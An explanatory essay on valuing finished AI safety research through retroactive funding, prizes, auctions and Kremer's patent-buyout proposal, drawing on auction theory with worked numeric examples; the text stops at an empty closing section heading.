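# Retroactive funding and prizes as ways to value past AI safety research

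## Paying for research after it is done

Retroactive funding pays for finished work, in an amount that depends on what the work achieved. Donors have tried it on charity projects, open-source software and, at a fairly small scale, AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Most funders of this research instead give grants before the work starts, based on a proposal and a guess at how the work will go.

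The amount paid for finished research may sometimes be close to its value, but it can just as easily reflect what the work cost or what one donor was willing to pay. These three amounts can be very different.

### Who carries the risk, and when

A grant pays for research before it is done. *Scientific Grant Funding* (Azoulay and Li, 2020) defines a grant mostly by what the funder gives up. The funder pays with no guarantee of success, cannot ask for the money back if the project fails, and does not tell the researcher exactly what to deliver.

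A bounty is a price that a funder posts in advance for a specified result and pays to whoever delivers it. The Netflix Prize, despite its name, was close to one. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to a team that could reduce the prediction error of its film recommendations by a set amount, and more than 2,000 teams entered. The losing teams bore their own costs. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) gives an older example of a prize with a well-defined goal, the Wolfskehl Prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its sponsors announced in 1908 and Andrew Wiles collected in 1997. In both cases the funder paid after the work was done but set the price beforehand, so the sum reflects what the funder expected the result to be worth.

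A prize, in the narrower sense, is money that a funder promises in advance and awards, after judging, to the best entries or to all that qualify. The judges look at finished work, but usually to rank it, so a $50,000 first prize goes to the best entry whether that entry is worth $5,000 or $5 million.

With a retroactive payment, the funder decides the amount after the work is done. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* describes the simplest version, in which a funder announces that she will give money to good things she likes, and then may pay once someone has done one.

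| Payment | When the funder judges the value | Who loses if the work fails | What the funder must settle in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before the work | The funder | Whom to pay, and a budget |
| Bounty | Before the work; afterwards she only checks delivery | The researcher | The exact result and its price |
| Prize | Purse before, choice of winners after | The researcher | The purse and the criteria |
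| Retroactive payment | After the work | The researcher, or whoever financed the work | A believable promise to pay |

Funders who pay for results don't have to estimate a budget, which *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (Challenge Works, 2026) counts among the attractions of prizes. Instead, they have to estimate roughly what the result is worth. To offer a bounty, they must also describe the result before anyone has it. Azoulay and Li think this rules out much exploratory research, where a funder often can't say what winning would look like until she has seen some submissions. A retroactive funder doesn't have to describe the result in advance, so she can pay for something that nobody would have thought to request.

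### Cost, willingness to pay and social value

A payment for research can reflect any of three quantities: the cost of the work, such as salaries, computing time and rent; the funder's willingness to pay, meaning the most she would give up to have the work exist; or the work's social value, meaning its worth to everyone it affects. Economists who write about science funding emphasize the gap between the last two. Carnehl and colleagues, for example, cite medical treatments whose social value far exceeds what any individual would pay.

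In an invented example, a safety paper cost $60,000 to produce and only three funders care about it. The first values the paper at $40,000, the second at $30,000 and the third at $20,000. Knowledge is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Each funder therefore benefits from the whole paper, and their values can be added together. The total is $90,000, which is $30,000 more than the paper cost, so it was worth writing.

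Yet none of the three funders would pay the whole $60,000 alone. Each also has a reason to wait for the other two to pay, because the paper will be free to read whoever funds it. If, after publication, the first funder pays all that the paper is worth to her, the public record will show a payment of $40,000. Anyone who took that for the paper's total value would conclude that the project had lost $20,000.

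Reimbursing the cost would produce a different error. A payment of $60,000 would cover the author's costs, but a worthless paper that cost as much would receive the same amount.

### The case for judging afterwards

The usual argument for waiting is that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful." Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote this in *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, a 2021 post with the team behind Optimism, a network built on Ethereum. He grants that people still argue about the past, but thinks ordinary voting methods can judge it reasonably well. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, likewise argues that funders can recognise success much more easily than they can predict it, since penicillin obviously worked and flying cars obviously did not.

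Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Projections vs. Evaluations*, explained the reasoning behind The Impact Purchase, a scheme that bought certificates of impact (claims to the credit for a project). They expected a funder who buys only completed work to spend less on prediction and on checking that grantees follow their plans. They also expected people to put more effort into doing the work well and less into fundraising. Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding*, the documentation of a system for recording such claims, argues that paying afterwards also encourages honest evaluation, because a funder who has already made a grant shares the grantee's wish for a good result, while one who has yet to decide what to pay wants an accurate one.

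Linda Linsefors, who organises AI safety events, gives two reasons in *The case for impact purchase* (2020) to pay for finished work, even though the money cannot have caused it. First, people who recently did something valuable will probably do more of it, so the payment can work as unrestricted support for someone with a track record. Second, paying now makes it believable that funders will also pay for later work, which gives others a reason to start their own. She notes that funders who want to support good people should consider who they are and what they might do next, whereas funders who want to encourage future work have to be predictable.

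The Hypercerts documentation also states that judging a project afterwards helps only if time resolves some of the uncertainty about its effect. If the effect is as clear at the start as at the end, waiting adds complexity, and a grant or a milestone bounty would work better. Safety research has the opposite problem, because much of the uncertainty remains at the end.

### Why safety research is hard to value even then

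Shavell and van Ypersele, in a comparison of government rewards with patents and copyrights, suggest that a government might base an inventor's reward on sales. The main difficulty with rewards, they say, is getting the information needed to set them. Safety researchers mostly publish their papers for free, so there are no sales to base a reward on. Citations and downloads are somewhat useful because they show that people read a paper, but they don't show what readers would have paid for it or whether it changed what anyone did.

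Funders also have trouble measuring the harm that safety research prevents. Doctors could watch patients recover on penicillin. But if a developer adopts a paper's method for detecting deceptive behaviour in a model and no disaster follows, funders can't tell whether the method prevented one or the danger was never real. They can check whether the method works in tests and whether developers use it, but they can't count the accidents it prevented, which is the benefit they wanted to pay for.

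Even when a success is visible, many people contributed to it. Donors who think about how to divide the credit usually measure counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) shows that this measure splits credit badly. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at roughly the same time, so the world would have had it even if one of them had not, and each has a counterfactual impact of zero. In another of its examples, two donors each put $1,000 into a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. The project needs both donors, so each can claim all 15 units. A retroactive funder who paid strictly by counterfactual impact would pay nothing for calculus and would pay for the project's 15 units twice.

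Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that credits each contributor with the average amount they add across every possible order of arrival. Whichever of Newton and Leibniz comes first adds all the value and the other adds none, so each is credited with half. The two donors get 7.5 units each. The shares always sum to the total, which someone dividing a fixed pot of money needs.

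This fix still leaves the funder guessing, because she has to estimate what every possible subset of the contributors would have achieved. The answer also depends on how she counts them. In Sempere's made-up vaccination campaign, a charity that sends out reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit drops to 45,454 for the same reminders. With a safety paper, the funder would likewise have to decide whether to count the laboratory as one contributor or to count the five authors, the engineers and the people who built the dataset separately.

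The hardest part is probably estimating what would have happened without the research, as a debate over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows. RLHF trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as a contribution to safety, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. He defended that work in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One commenter estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of investment would have, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano answered that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that somebody would have built RLHF anyway. He also objected that if people made causal claims this large for every important model and company, the total would far exceed everything that had happened.

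He partly relented on that last point. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't have to add up in the same way. If AI investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each account for a $10 billion swing. By the end he guessed that holding back the ChatGPT release would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the commenter's figure was eight to sixteen. Their ranges did not overlap, although both were well informed, one had helped to create the method, and the work was several years old. Both also considered the acceleration harmful, so a retroactive funder would have had to decide whether RLHF research did good on balance before deciding how much to pay.

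Waiting longer before judging research might help. In the 1960s the US National Science Foundation supported the discovery of a heat-tolerant bacterium in Yellowstone, which Azoulay and Li describe as the sort of project critics might have called wasteful. In the 1980s the bacterium became the key to the polymerase chain reaction, the technique behind much of modern genetics. A funder who had judged the discovery after five years would have paid very little for it. But a payment that arrives decades later is not much use to a researcher who needs income now.

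### Someone has to pay first

Money that arrives after the work cannot buy the equipment for it. This is one reason grants replaced prizes, which were fairly common in the 1700s. Hanson's *Prizes versus Grants* quotes a New York Times account that says that as science advanced, researchers had to buy expensive equipment and hire staff before they had any chance of a discovery. Another reason, according to the same account, is that grants made life easier for the officials who ran them and the scientists who received them. Azoulay and Li write that anyone who works for a reward on completion must "put up capital and bear substantial risk upfront", and that this limits both who can take part and what they attempt.

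Linsefors likes retroactive payment but still runs into the problem of upfront expenses. She had organised two AI safety events while living at the EA Hotel, a residence for people doing charitable work, which also served as her venue, so money was not an issue. After she moved out, she planned to repeat only one of them, because the other drew mostly students, who could not pay much. She was happy to risk her own time on an event that might earn nothing, but not the cost of travel and a venue. For such cases, she suggests a grant to cover unavoidable expenses and a further payment if the project succeeds.

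Another answer is to bring in investors, who finance a project early in return for a share of any later payment, as the funding platform Manifund has arranged with tradable impact certificates. A fair retroactive payment then has to compensate investors for the projects that fail. *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* gives the example of an AI safety conference that would merit a $20,000 grant and has a 50% chance of going well. An investor who puts up the $20,000 gets nothing half the time, so a success must pay $40,000 for the investor to break even on average.

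The same arithmetic applies to the $60,000 paper. If such a project succeeds with probability *p* and is otherwise worthless, its investors need $60,000 divided by *p* on success to break even. At a probability of 80% that is $75,000, which the three funders could cover between them. At 50% it is $120,000, more than the $90,000 that the finished paper is worth to the three combined. If the probability was below two in three, the project was a bad bet even though the paper came out well. If a funder reimburses only the $60,000 spent, the investors lose money on average unless success was certain.

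## What auctions can reveal with few bidders and uncertain value

The example assumed that everyone knew the $60,000 safety paper was worth $40,000, $30,000 and $20,000 to its three funders. A real organiser would have to find this out, and if she asked, each funder would have a reason to understate the paper's value in the hope of paying less. Auction theory studies how to get bidders to reveal their values honestly and what the resulting price means. Its main results hold only under exact conditions, and a sale of finished safety research fails to meet several of them.

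### Paying the second-highest bid

Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed that the highest bidder should win but pay only the second-highest bid. To see why this produces honest bids, suppose a desk is worth $400 to one bidder. Economists call this a private value because each bidder has her own and knows what it is. If she bids $350 and the best rival bid is $370, she loses a desk she could have bought for $30 less than it is worth to her. If she bids $450 and the best rival bid is $430, she wins but overpays by $30. In every other case the false bid changes nothing, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. An honest bid therefore does at least as well as any other, whatever her rivals do. LibreTexts' *Vickrey Auction* gives the same argument in general form. Rules under which each participant does best by telling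 the truth are called incentive-compatible.

If the three funders bid for the safety paper as they would for a desk, the first wins with $40,000 and pays $30,000. Open auctions with a rising or falling price, and sealed bids where the winner pays her own bid, all earn the same on average as Vickrey's rule when bidders are indifferent to risk and their private values are independent of one another. Milgrom and Weber (1982) review this result in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*. In each case, the expected price is the expected value of the object to the runner-up.

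That is a sensible price for a desk, because only one person can have it, and the runner-up's value is what the others give up when the winner takes it. But a published paper is a public good, which all three funders can use. The $30,000 price is only a third of the $90,000 that the paper is worth to them together, and half of what it cost.

### When the losers benefit too

An organiser could recover the $90,000 by adding up the three sealed bids and ignoring the price, if the bids were still honest. But the argument for honest bidding depends on losing bidders receiving nothing.

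Suppose the author will publish only once somebody buys the paper. If the first funder bids honestly, she pays $30,000 for something worth $40,000 to her and gains $10,000. If she bids nothing, the second funder wins and pays $20,000, and the first funder reads the paper for free, gaining $40,000. She does better by bidding nothing, but the second funder can reason the same way, and if all three hold back, nobody buys the paper. This free-riding is worse when the paper is already online, as finished research usually is, because a funder then has reason to bid only for the credit for having paid and whatever encouragement her payment gives to future work.

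*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) cites a result by Laffont and Maskin about public goods. For a very general class of public goods problems, there may be no incentive-compatible scheme that guarantees both the efficient amount of the good and everyone's voluntary participation. An organiser may therefore have to accept some waste, compel people to contribute or add her own money.

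In *Private Valuation of a Public Good in Three Auction Mechanisms*, Dragicevic and Ettinger (2011) investigated why people sometimes pay for public goods anyway. They recruited 102 students at the École Polytechnique in France and auctioned certificates that each offset one ton of carbon by planting trees. In the second-price auction group, 17 buyers received €15 each and bid in ten rounds, one of which counted. Exactly one certificate would be sold whatever anyone bid, so a student who cared only about the climate had no reason to bid. The average bid was still €3.47 in the first round and €6.59 in the tenth.

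Another group faced a price drawn at random. Each buyer bought a certificate if the price was no higher than her bid, so a higher bid did make an extra ton of offsetting more likely. Over all rounds, bids and sellers' asking prices together averaged €8.57 in this group and €7.26 under the second-price rule. Dragicevic and Ettinger interpret the €1.31 difference as the value of the offset itself. They attribute most of the remaining €7.26 to private benefits, such as the pleasure of giving, relief from guilt or public recognition.

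This estimate is rough because the groups contained different students, and Dragicevic and Ettinger think the random-price rule is easier to understand, which could account for some of the gap. But if the estimate is even approximately right, an auction of credit for published research would mostly measure how much funders like to be named as its buyers. In the first second-price round, students who already owned a certificate asked for about three times as much as buyers offered, and in the last they still asked for 1.4 times as much. This difference between asking prices and offers could also matter in a reverse auction like The Impact Purchase of 2015, where sellers name the prices.

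### The winner's curse

If the funders don't care about credit and each wants to pay what the paper is worth to the world, they are all trying to estimate the same number, which economists call a common value. The standard example is an oil field. In his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, Wilson (2021) recalls that he came to the problem through a case study of offshore oil leases, where companies had to base their bids on imperfect estimates of how much oil was there and what it would sell for.

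The highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the value most, which is called the winner's curse. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes Capen, Clapp and Campbell's explanation for oil leases. A company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued, so its estimates can be right on average for all the tracts it bids on but too optimistic for the ones it wins.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose the paper's true value is $90,000 and each funder's estimate is off by up to $40,000 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The estimates then lie between $50,000 and $130,000. Assume each funder naively bids her estimate.

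On average, two estimates divide the $80,000 range into three equal parts, at about $76,700 and $103,300. The funder who guessed $103,300 wins but pays the other funder's bid, about $13,300 below the true value. With five bidders, the gaps shrink to about $13,300 each. The second-highest estimate is two gaps below the top of the range, at about $103,300, so the price is about $13,300 too high. In general, if errors range from −*a* to +*a* and there are *n* bidders, the expected error in the price is *a*(*n* − 3)/(*n* + 1).

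Careful bidders would lower their bids to allow for this, and Milgrom and Weber derive by how much. In a second-price auction, a slightly higher or lower bid changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is almost equal to it. A bidder should therefore bid what the paper would be worth, on average, if her estimate were tied for the highest. With five bidders, such a tie means that the other three made lower estimates, so hers is probably too high. With only two bidders, she doesn't need to lower her bid, because there are no lower estimates to suggest that hers is too high.

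If the errors are like those in the example and bidders have no prior opinion about the value, the right reduction is *a*(*n* − 2)/*n*. The price is then on average 2*a*(*n* − 1)/(*n*(*n* + 1)) below the true value.

| Bidders | Error in the winner's own estimate | Price error if all bid their estimates | Correct reduction in each bid | Price error after the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +$13,300 | −$13,300 | $0 | −$13,300 |
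| 3 | +$20,000 | $0 | $13,300 | −$13,300 |
| 5 | +$26,700 | +$13,300 | $24,000 | −$10,700 |
| 10 | +$32,700 | +$25,500 | $32,000 | −$6,500 |
| 50 | +$38,400 | +$36,900 | $38,400 | −$1,500 |

With naive bidders, the same paper sells for about $26,700 more when five funders bid than when two do. Papers on fashionable topics probably attract more bidders, so the difference between their prices and those of obscure papers would partly reflect the number of bidders.

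The price in a single sale can also be far from the average. With three naive bidders, the expected error is zero, but the standard deviation of the price, which measures how far it typically is from the paper's value, is about $17,900. An organiser who sells one paper once cannot tell whether the price was too high or too low.

Professionals have found it difficult to correct for the winner's curse. Wilson, who advised on bidding for offshore leases throughout the 1970s, was struck by how hard decision makers found it to take in the curse's implications. He recalls that they were often more interested in "bidding to win" than in improving their valuations. Milgrom and Weber mention petroleum engineers' claim that the curse caused oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s.

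The students in the carbon experiment had an easier task, since they only had to bid what a certificate was worth to them, and the organisers told them that honest bids were best. Their average second-price bid still rose by 90% over ten rounds. They may have been learning the rules or working out what they wanted, but either way their first bids were a poor guide to their later ones.

*The Winner’s Curse and Linkage* points out that oil companies can use the size of their past errors to correct new estimates. After drilling, they know roughly how much oil was there. A funder who bought a safety paper three years ago may still not know what it was worth, so she can't work out how far off her estimates usually are. The correction in the table depends on the $40,000 figure, which nobody has for safety research.

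### How many bidders a price needs

In price discovery, bids or trades turn scattered information into a price. In the last column of the table, the price gets closer to the true value as careful bidders join. Economists have worked out the general conditions under which this happens.

Wilson's own result, from 1977, concerned the sale of a single object worth the same to every bidder. Bidders make independent estimates, given that value, and the price converges to the value as the number of bidders grows. In his lecture, Wilson calls the argument awkward because the range of possible estimates had to move with the value. It does in the example above, where nobody can estimate the paper at more than $40,000 above its value. With very many bidders, the highest estimate is therefore almost exactly $40,000 too high, and careful bidders know how much to subtract. Real evaluators of research have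 no such hard limit on how wrong they can be.

*A Convergence Theorem for Competitive Bidding with Differential Information* (Milgrom 1979) gives the exact condition under which the winning bid converges to the object's true value as the number of bidders grows. Roughly, some high estimates must be so much more likely for a valuable object than for a less valuable one that they practically rule out the lower value. No bidder has to know the value. Milgrom and Weber explain that one bid can carry so much information because the winner's estimate was the highest, so her bid puts an upper limit on everyone else's estimates.

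Research could fail the condition if, for example, funders can only tell whether a paper looks important, and they are right four times out of five. With a thousand bidders, some will think the paper is important whether it is or not. The highest bid will come from one of them in both cases, so funders can't use it to tell whether the paper is important.

Selling many identical objects can also produce an informative price. *The Loser's Curse and Information Aggregation in Common Value Auctions* (Swinkels and Pesendorfer, 1997) studies auctions in which the *k* highest bidders each get one object and all pay the highest losing bid. The price converges to the true value if and only if the number of winners and the number of losers both grow without limit. This is compatible with Milgrom's result for a single object only if no estimate is as conclusive as his condition requires.

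With 100 identical objects and 200 bidders, the price is the 101st bid, which comes from near the middle of the ranking, where errors in both directions tend to cancel out. If the bidders bid their estimates and their errors were like those in the example, this price would typically miss the true value by only about $2,800. When a seller has only one object, the price comes from the most optimistic bidders. Kremer and Skrzypacz show that when the number of bidders is very large, bids further down the ranking carry more information, although even the top bid carries some.

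Safety research is far from these conditions. Each paper is unique and might attract only three funders. Even very valuable things commonly attract few bidders. Maskin notes that when the US government sold radio spectrum, there were often only two or three serious bidders for a licence. Most of the theory also assumes that bidders know exactly how many rivals they face, an assumption that Harstad, Pekeč and Tsetlin (2005) set out to relax. Donors deciding whether to bid on a research paper would often not know how many others were bidding.

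The most serious problem is probably that bidders' estimates aren't independent. Safety funders read the same reviews and talk to the same experts. If one respected reviewer persuades them all that a paper is worth $20,000 more than it is, the mistake affects every bid, and recruiting fifty more funders who trust the same reviewer won't remove it.

Dividing the credit for a paper into shares could help a little. Wilson describes a model by Du and Zhu in which each trader submits how much he would buy or sell at each price. The price that clears the market then equals the average of the traders' estimates. With five funders from the worked example, that average would typically be off by about $10,300, with no tendency to be high or low. However, Du and Zhu assume fairly special preferences, and averaging doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares.

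### Publishing evaluations before the sale

An organiser with only a few bidders can still give them better information. Milgrom and Weber show that a seller who has information about an object's quality, such as an expert appraisal, raises the expected price by committing to publish it. In the example with two careful bidders, the price is $13,300 too low on average, and that shortfall is the winner's profit from knowing something her rival doesn't. If the organiser published an evaluation that established the value exactly, both would bid $90,000 and the shortfall would disappear. A less accurate evaluation would remove part of it.

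If the seller publishes only the favourable evaluations, bidders who know about this policy will treat a missing report as bad news. Milgrom and Weber prove that no way of censoring, blurring or summarising the information earns her more on average than always publishing all of it.

They assume that bidders believe the report, bid carefully and are in symmetric positions, and that a high estimate by one bidder makes high estimates by the others more likely. If five bidders were naive, an exact evaluation would lower the price from $103,300 to $90,000. An organiser who wants to learn the paper's value should welcome this decrease as much as an increase, though the author would probably prefer an increase.

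Symmetry between bidders is harder to defend, because an AI developer that has tried a paper's method on its own models knows much more about it than a private donor does. *The value of information in a sealed-bid auction* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) analyzes auctions in which one bidder is better informed than the rest. In that setting, publishing the seller's information usually still raises the price, especially if the informed bidder already knew it. But publishing can lower the price when the information complements what that bidder knows. For instance, a published test might show that a method works only on models of a certain design. If only the developer knows whether its next model will have that design, the other bidders have more reason than before to worry about bidding against it.

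In an open auction with a rising price, bidders also learn from when their rivals drop out. Milgrom and Weber find that this format raises more on average than sealed bids when bidders are unsure of the value. With only two bidders the advantage disappears, because the sale ends as soon as one drops out.

An auction still needs someone to evaluate the research, and bidders have little reason to do it. Milgrom and Weber give an example in which two bidders share the same good estimate of an item's value and a third has a worse but independent one. The two well-informed bidders expect no profit because they bid against each other with the same information, while the third can make a profit. A funder who spends weeks studying a paper therefore gains nothing in the auction if another funder has learned the same things. An organiser who wants careful evaluations may have to pay for them.

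### Another bidder or a minimum price

A researcher worried about a low price could set a reserve price, a minimum below which she won't sell, or spend her time looking for another bidder. *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) compares the two options for a seller who wants to maximize revenue.

Suppose each funder has a private value for the paper, and any amount between $0 and $60,000 is equally likely. With two funders and no reserve, the expected price is the lower of their values, which averages a third of the maximum, or $20,000. The reserve that raises the most on average is $30,000. A quarter of the time, both funders value the paper below that, and it goes unsold. Half the time, only one values it above the reserve, and that funder pays $30,000. In the remaining quarter, both value it above the reserve, and the price averages $40,000. The researcher therefore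 receives $25,000 on average.

If she finds a third funder instead and sets no reserve, the expected price is $30,000, half the maximum. The extra bidder adds twice as much as the best possible reserve would. She also doesn't need to know how the funders' values are distributed, as she would to choose the right reserve.

Bulow and Klemperer prove that an auction with one more bidder and no reserve earns the seller more on average than an auction that ends with a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the last remaining bidder. The result holds for any number of bidders, and for private values, common values and mixtures of the two. They assume that bidders are symmetric, that their private information is independent or tends to rise and fall together, and that the revenue from selling to slightly less keen buyers declines in a regular way. Bidders must also be serious, meaning that the object is worth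 at least as much to each of them as to the seller.

Inviting another funder does not guarantee another serious bidder. Bulow and Klemperer show that for two buyers with no reserve to bring in at least as much as one buyer facing the best reserve, the second buyer must be serious with a probability of at least 75%. In the funder example, the researcher would do better with two funders and the reserve unless the third funder is serious at least half the time. Bulow and Klemperer also note that the seriousness assumption is less likely to hold under common values than under private ones. For example, funders who conclude that RLHF research did harm won't bid above zero for it, however many of them the organiser invites.

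*Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* objects that Bulow and Klemperer do not explain how a seller attracts the extra bidder. Funders will compete only if they expect to gain from it, and reading a technical paper closely enough to value it takes time. If that time costs each funder $3,000, three funders spend $9,000 and two of them get no paper. In later work, Bulow and Klemperer themselves write that auctions are inefficient when entry is costly. Approaching buyers in turn is more efficient because later buyers can see the early bids before deciding whether to investigate.

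More revenue also doesn't always mean a more accurate price. *Countering the Winners Curse* examines common-value sales in which the curse is strong. If the seller does best by always selling, she should post the highest price that even the most pessimistic bidder would accept, which earns her more than an ordinary auction. But a price that every bidder would accept is weak evidence of what the object is worth.

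### One buyer and one seller

A researcher will often find only one interested funder, and the two then have to bargain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile sale goes through. They assume that each side knows its own value but not the other's, that the two values are independent, and that both sides are risk-neutral. They also assume that the values vary continuously over overlapping ranges, that either side may refuse to take part, and that no outsider adds money.

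Suppose the paper, or the credit for it, could be worth anything from $0 to $60,000 to the funder, and keeping it could be worth anything in the same range to the researcher. Each writes down a price, and if the funder's is higher, the sale goes ahead at the midpoint. The researcher has a reason to ask for more than the credit is worth to them, and the funder has a reason to offer less. A researcher who values the credit at $24,000 should ask for $31,000, and a funder who values it at $36,000 should offer $29,000. They fail to agree, even though the credit is worth $12,000 more to the funder than to the researcher.

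With these strategies, a sale takes place only if the funder's value exceeds the researcher's by at least $15,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary procedure does better on average in this example. For every worthwhile sale to happen, an outsider would have to contribute an average of at least $10,000 per negotiation, including negotiations that end without a sale.

About 44% of the worthwhile sales fall through, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so the two sides lose only about 16% of the total possible benefit. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can limit the loss to half if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The theorem that some worthwhile sales must fall through also has exceptions. If the researcher's value is either $10,000 or $40,000 and the funder's is either $0 or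 $30,000, a fixed price of $20,000 completes every worthwhile sale.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists a series of results in which the waste disappears as the numbers of buyers and sellers both grow. Safety research may have plenty of sellers, but that doesn't help much if there are few buyers. Trading several assets at once adds further complications. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, gives the example of negotiations over patent portfolios, where the technologies may overlap. A funder who wants to buy the credit for a researcher's last five papers would have a similar problem.

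The assumption of independent private values is doubtful here because the researcher and the funder are both partly estimating the paper's effect on the world, and the researcher usually knows more about the paper's flaws. If she quickly accepts a low offer, the funder may reasonably suspect that something is wrong with the paper.

Bargaining over a finished paper can also lead to a sale whose price doesn't show outsiders what the paper achieved. The costs of writing it are already spent, so a researcher who places no value on keeping the credit might accept any positive amount. A funder who knows this can offer $1, and the sale goes through every time, which is efficient in Myerson and Satterthwaite's sense. If the researcher can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand instead, Bulow and Klemperer's single-buyer example implies that the researcher should ask for $30,000, which the funder will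 accept half the time. The same paper could therefore sell for $1 or $30,000, depending on who gets to name the price. A researcher who expected the $1 offer would have had no financial reason to write the paper.

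## Kremer's proposal to value finished inventions by auction

An inventor who counts on a government reward is in much the same position as a researcher facing a $1 offer, because once she has paid for the work, officials can offer her very little and she may have to take it. Michael Kremer's *Patent Buyouts* (1998) proposed using bids from rival companies to set the reward instead. The proposal was meant for patents, mainly on medicines, and put no price on any AI safety work, but it addresses the problem of the $60,000 paper, whose auction price was only a third of its combined worth to its three funders.

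A patent rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly. She can charge high prices, so some people who would benefit from the invention go without it, and rivals spend money developing substitutes to capture some of her profits. A government that bought the patent and let everyone use the invention would avoid both problems, but it would have to decide how much to pay.

### How a buyout works

An inventor who wants to sell her patent asks for an auction and covers its administrative costs. Other companies submit sealed bids under the second-price rule. Their bids show roughly what the patent is worth to a private owner, which is mostly the monopoly profit. The government multiplies this value by a fixed markup and offers the result to the inventor, who can accept it or keep her patent. If she accepts, the government usually places the invention in the public domain, where anyone can use it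 for free.

If the government bought every patent, bidders would never have to pay, and they could bid anything. The government therefore picks a few patents at random and sells them to the highest bidder. Kremer doesn't say how many, but the economics blog Marginal Revolution uses 10% as an illustration.

Suppose the auction price is $10 million and the markup is two.

| What happens to the patent | Chance | Inventor receives | Highest bidder pays | Net cost to the government |
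|---|---|---|---|---|
| It enters the public domain | 90% | $20 million | Nothing | $20 million |
| The highest bidder gets it | 10% | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Average | | $20 million | $1 million | $19 million |

The small chance of a sale doesn't change anyone's best bid. A bid affects a company's profit only if the sale goes ahead, and in that case the company does best by bidding its true valuation, for the same reason as in any second-price auction.

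However, companies have less reason to study the patent. A company that expects to make $500,000 from owning it would make only $50,000 on average from bidding, so it wouldn't spend $60,000 to find out what the patent is worth. Kremer expects bidding costs to matter less for approved medicines, which tend to be valuable and have already been through clinical trials that give bidders a lot of information.

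### Why the government pays more than the price

The bids leave out what an invention is worth to everyone except the patent's owner. Many customers would have paid more than the price, and other researchers can build on the idea. Kremer adds the markup to cover these benefits.

Kremer bases the size of the markup on studies of the returns to research. One study of 17 innovations found an average return of 56% a year to society and 25% to the companies that made them. From this and similar work, he concludes that the social return is at least twice the private one. Ending monopoly prices would let more people use the invention, which he estimates would raise the ratio to 2.5. He also guesses that a quarter of research money is wasted on duplication, and excluding it raises the ratio for original work to 3.33. He mostly uses a ratio of two, to be conservative.

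The markup also makes inventors more willing to sell. Suppose an inventor knows what her patent is worth, but bidders know only that it is worth between $4 million and $16 million, with every value equally likely. Without a markup, an offer of $10 million would attract only inventors whose patents were worth less than that, and those patents would be worth $7 million on average. Bidders who realised this would bid less, which would drive away more inventors, until bids fell to $4 million and practically nobody sold. With a markup of two, companies can bid $10 million, the average value of all the patents, because the government then offers $20 million and every inventor accepts.

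Kremer grants that this works less well if a few patents are worth far more than the rest and only their inventors know which ones. The same may well be true of research papers.

### Stopping inventors from buying bids

Kremer thinks collusion may be the main weakness of his scheme. In the example, adding $1 million to the price brings the inventor an extra $2 million for certain. A colluding winning bidder would have to pay the added $1 million only one time in ten, or $100,000 on average. The two could share an expected gain of $1.9 million at the government's expense.

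His main safeguard is to calculate the offer from the third-highest bid, so that an inventor would have to bribe three companies instead of one. If the highest bid is usually a fair estimate of private value and is usually 1.25 times the third-highest bid, an offer of twice the private value would be 2.5 times the third-highest bid. A third-highest bid of $8 million would again give the inventor $20 million. An auction for a safety paper would quite likely have only two bidders, and so no third bid from which to calculate the offer.

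Officials could also force a bidder they suspect of inflating a bid to buy the patent. If they think a patent is worth $10 million and someone bids $15 million, they can offer the inventor $1 more than their estimate and make the bidder buy the patent for $15 million. Kremer would also reward whistle-blowers, require deposits from bidders, keep lists of bidders who regularly lose money and forbid inventors to buy their patents back.

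In another version, the government pays the inventor only if the random sale goes ahead. The payment is the lower of the bid and the buyer's actual profits, multiplied by the markup and divided by the chance of sale. With a markup of two and a 10% chance of sale, the inventor gets twenty times the lower figure one time in ten, or twice that figure on average. Bribing a bidder to bid high no longer helps unless the profits are high too, although the inventor might pay the buyer to inflate sales.

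Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2010), in *Prizes and Patents*, list Kremer's auction among the schemes open to manipulation, because an inventor can use accomplices as bidders. In their model, prizes based on market information work perfectly if the inventor can't manipulate that information. If manipulation costs nothing, the information is worthless and the government should use only patents. If manipulation is possible but expensive, a mix of patents and prizes can be best.

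Kremer replies that some institutions, such as peer review, work fairly well despite being easy to abuse. He also suggests lowering the markup if collusion is common. For example, if the right markup is three and collusion raises prices by half, the government can offer a markup of two.

### The daguerreotype and the cotton gin

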